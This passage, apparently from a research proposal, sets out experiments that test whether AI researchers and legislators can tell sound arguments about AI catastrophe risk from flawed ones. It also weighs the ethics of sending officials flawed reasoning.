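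This method measures whether researchers recognize the quality of an argument, not whether that quality changes their p(doom). However, if they rated sound arguments for AI risk no higher than flawed ones, but did rate sound arguments against it higher than flawed ones, ignorance of logic would be a poor explanation. Their ratings of the same eight arguments would also show whether reinforcement-learning researchers judge them differently from computer-vision researchers, or whether the two groups differ only in their starting beliefs.

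Testing flawed arguments on officials also raises an ethical problem, because they might act on one before anyone corrects it. Schiff and Schiff showed that researchers can send different emails at random to thousands of legislative offices, but sending half of them bad reasoning about a possible catastrophe would be hard to justify. A safer experiment would send some offices the sound argument and others only its opening and conclusion, with a link in both emails to a short question about how likely the danger is. This would test whether giving legislators a reason affects their response, but not whether they can tell a good reason from a bad one. Researchers could test that by asking willing officials to rate sound and flawed arguments, and could explain the flaws to them as soon as they finish.
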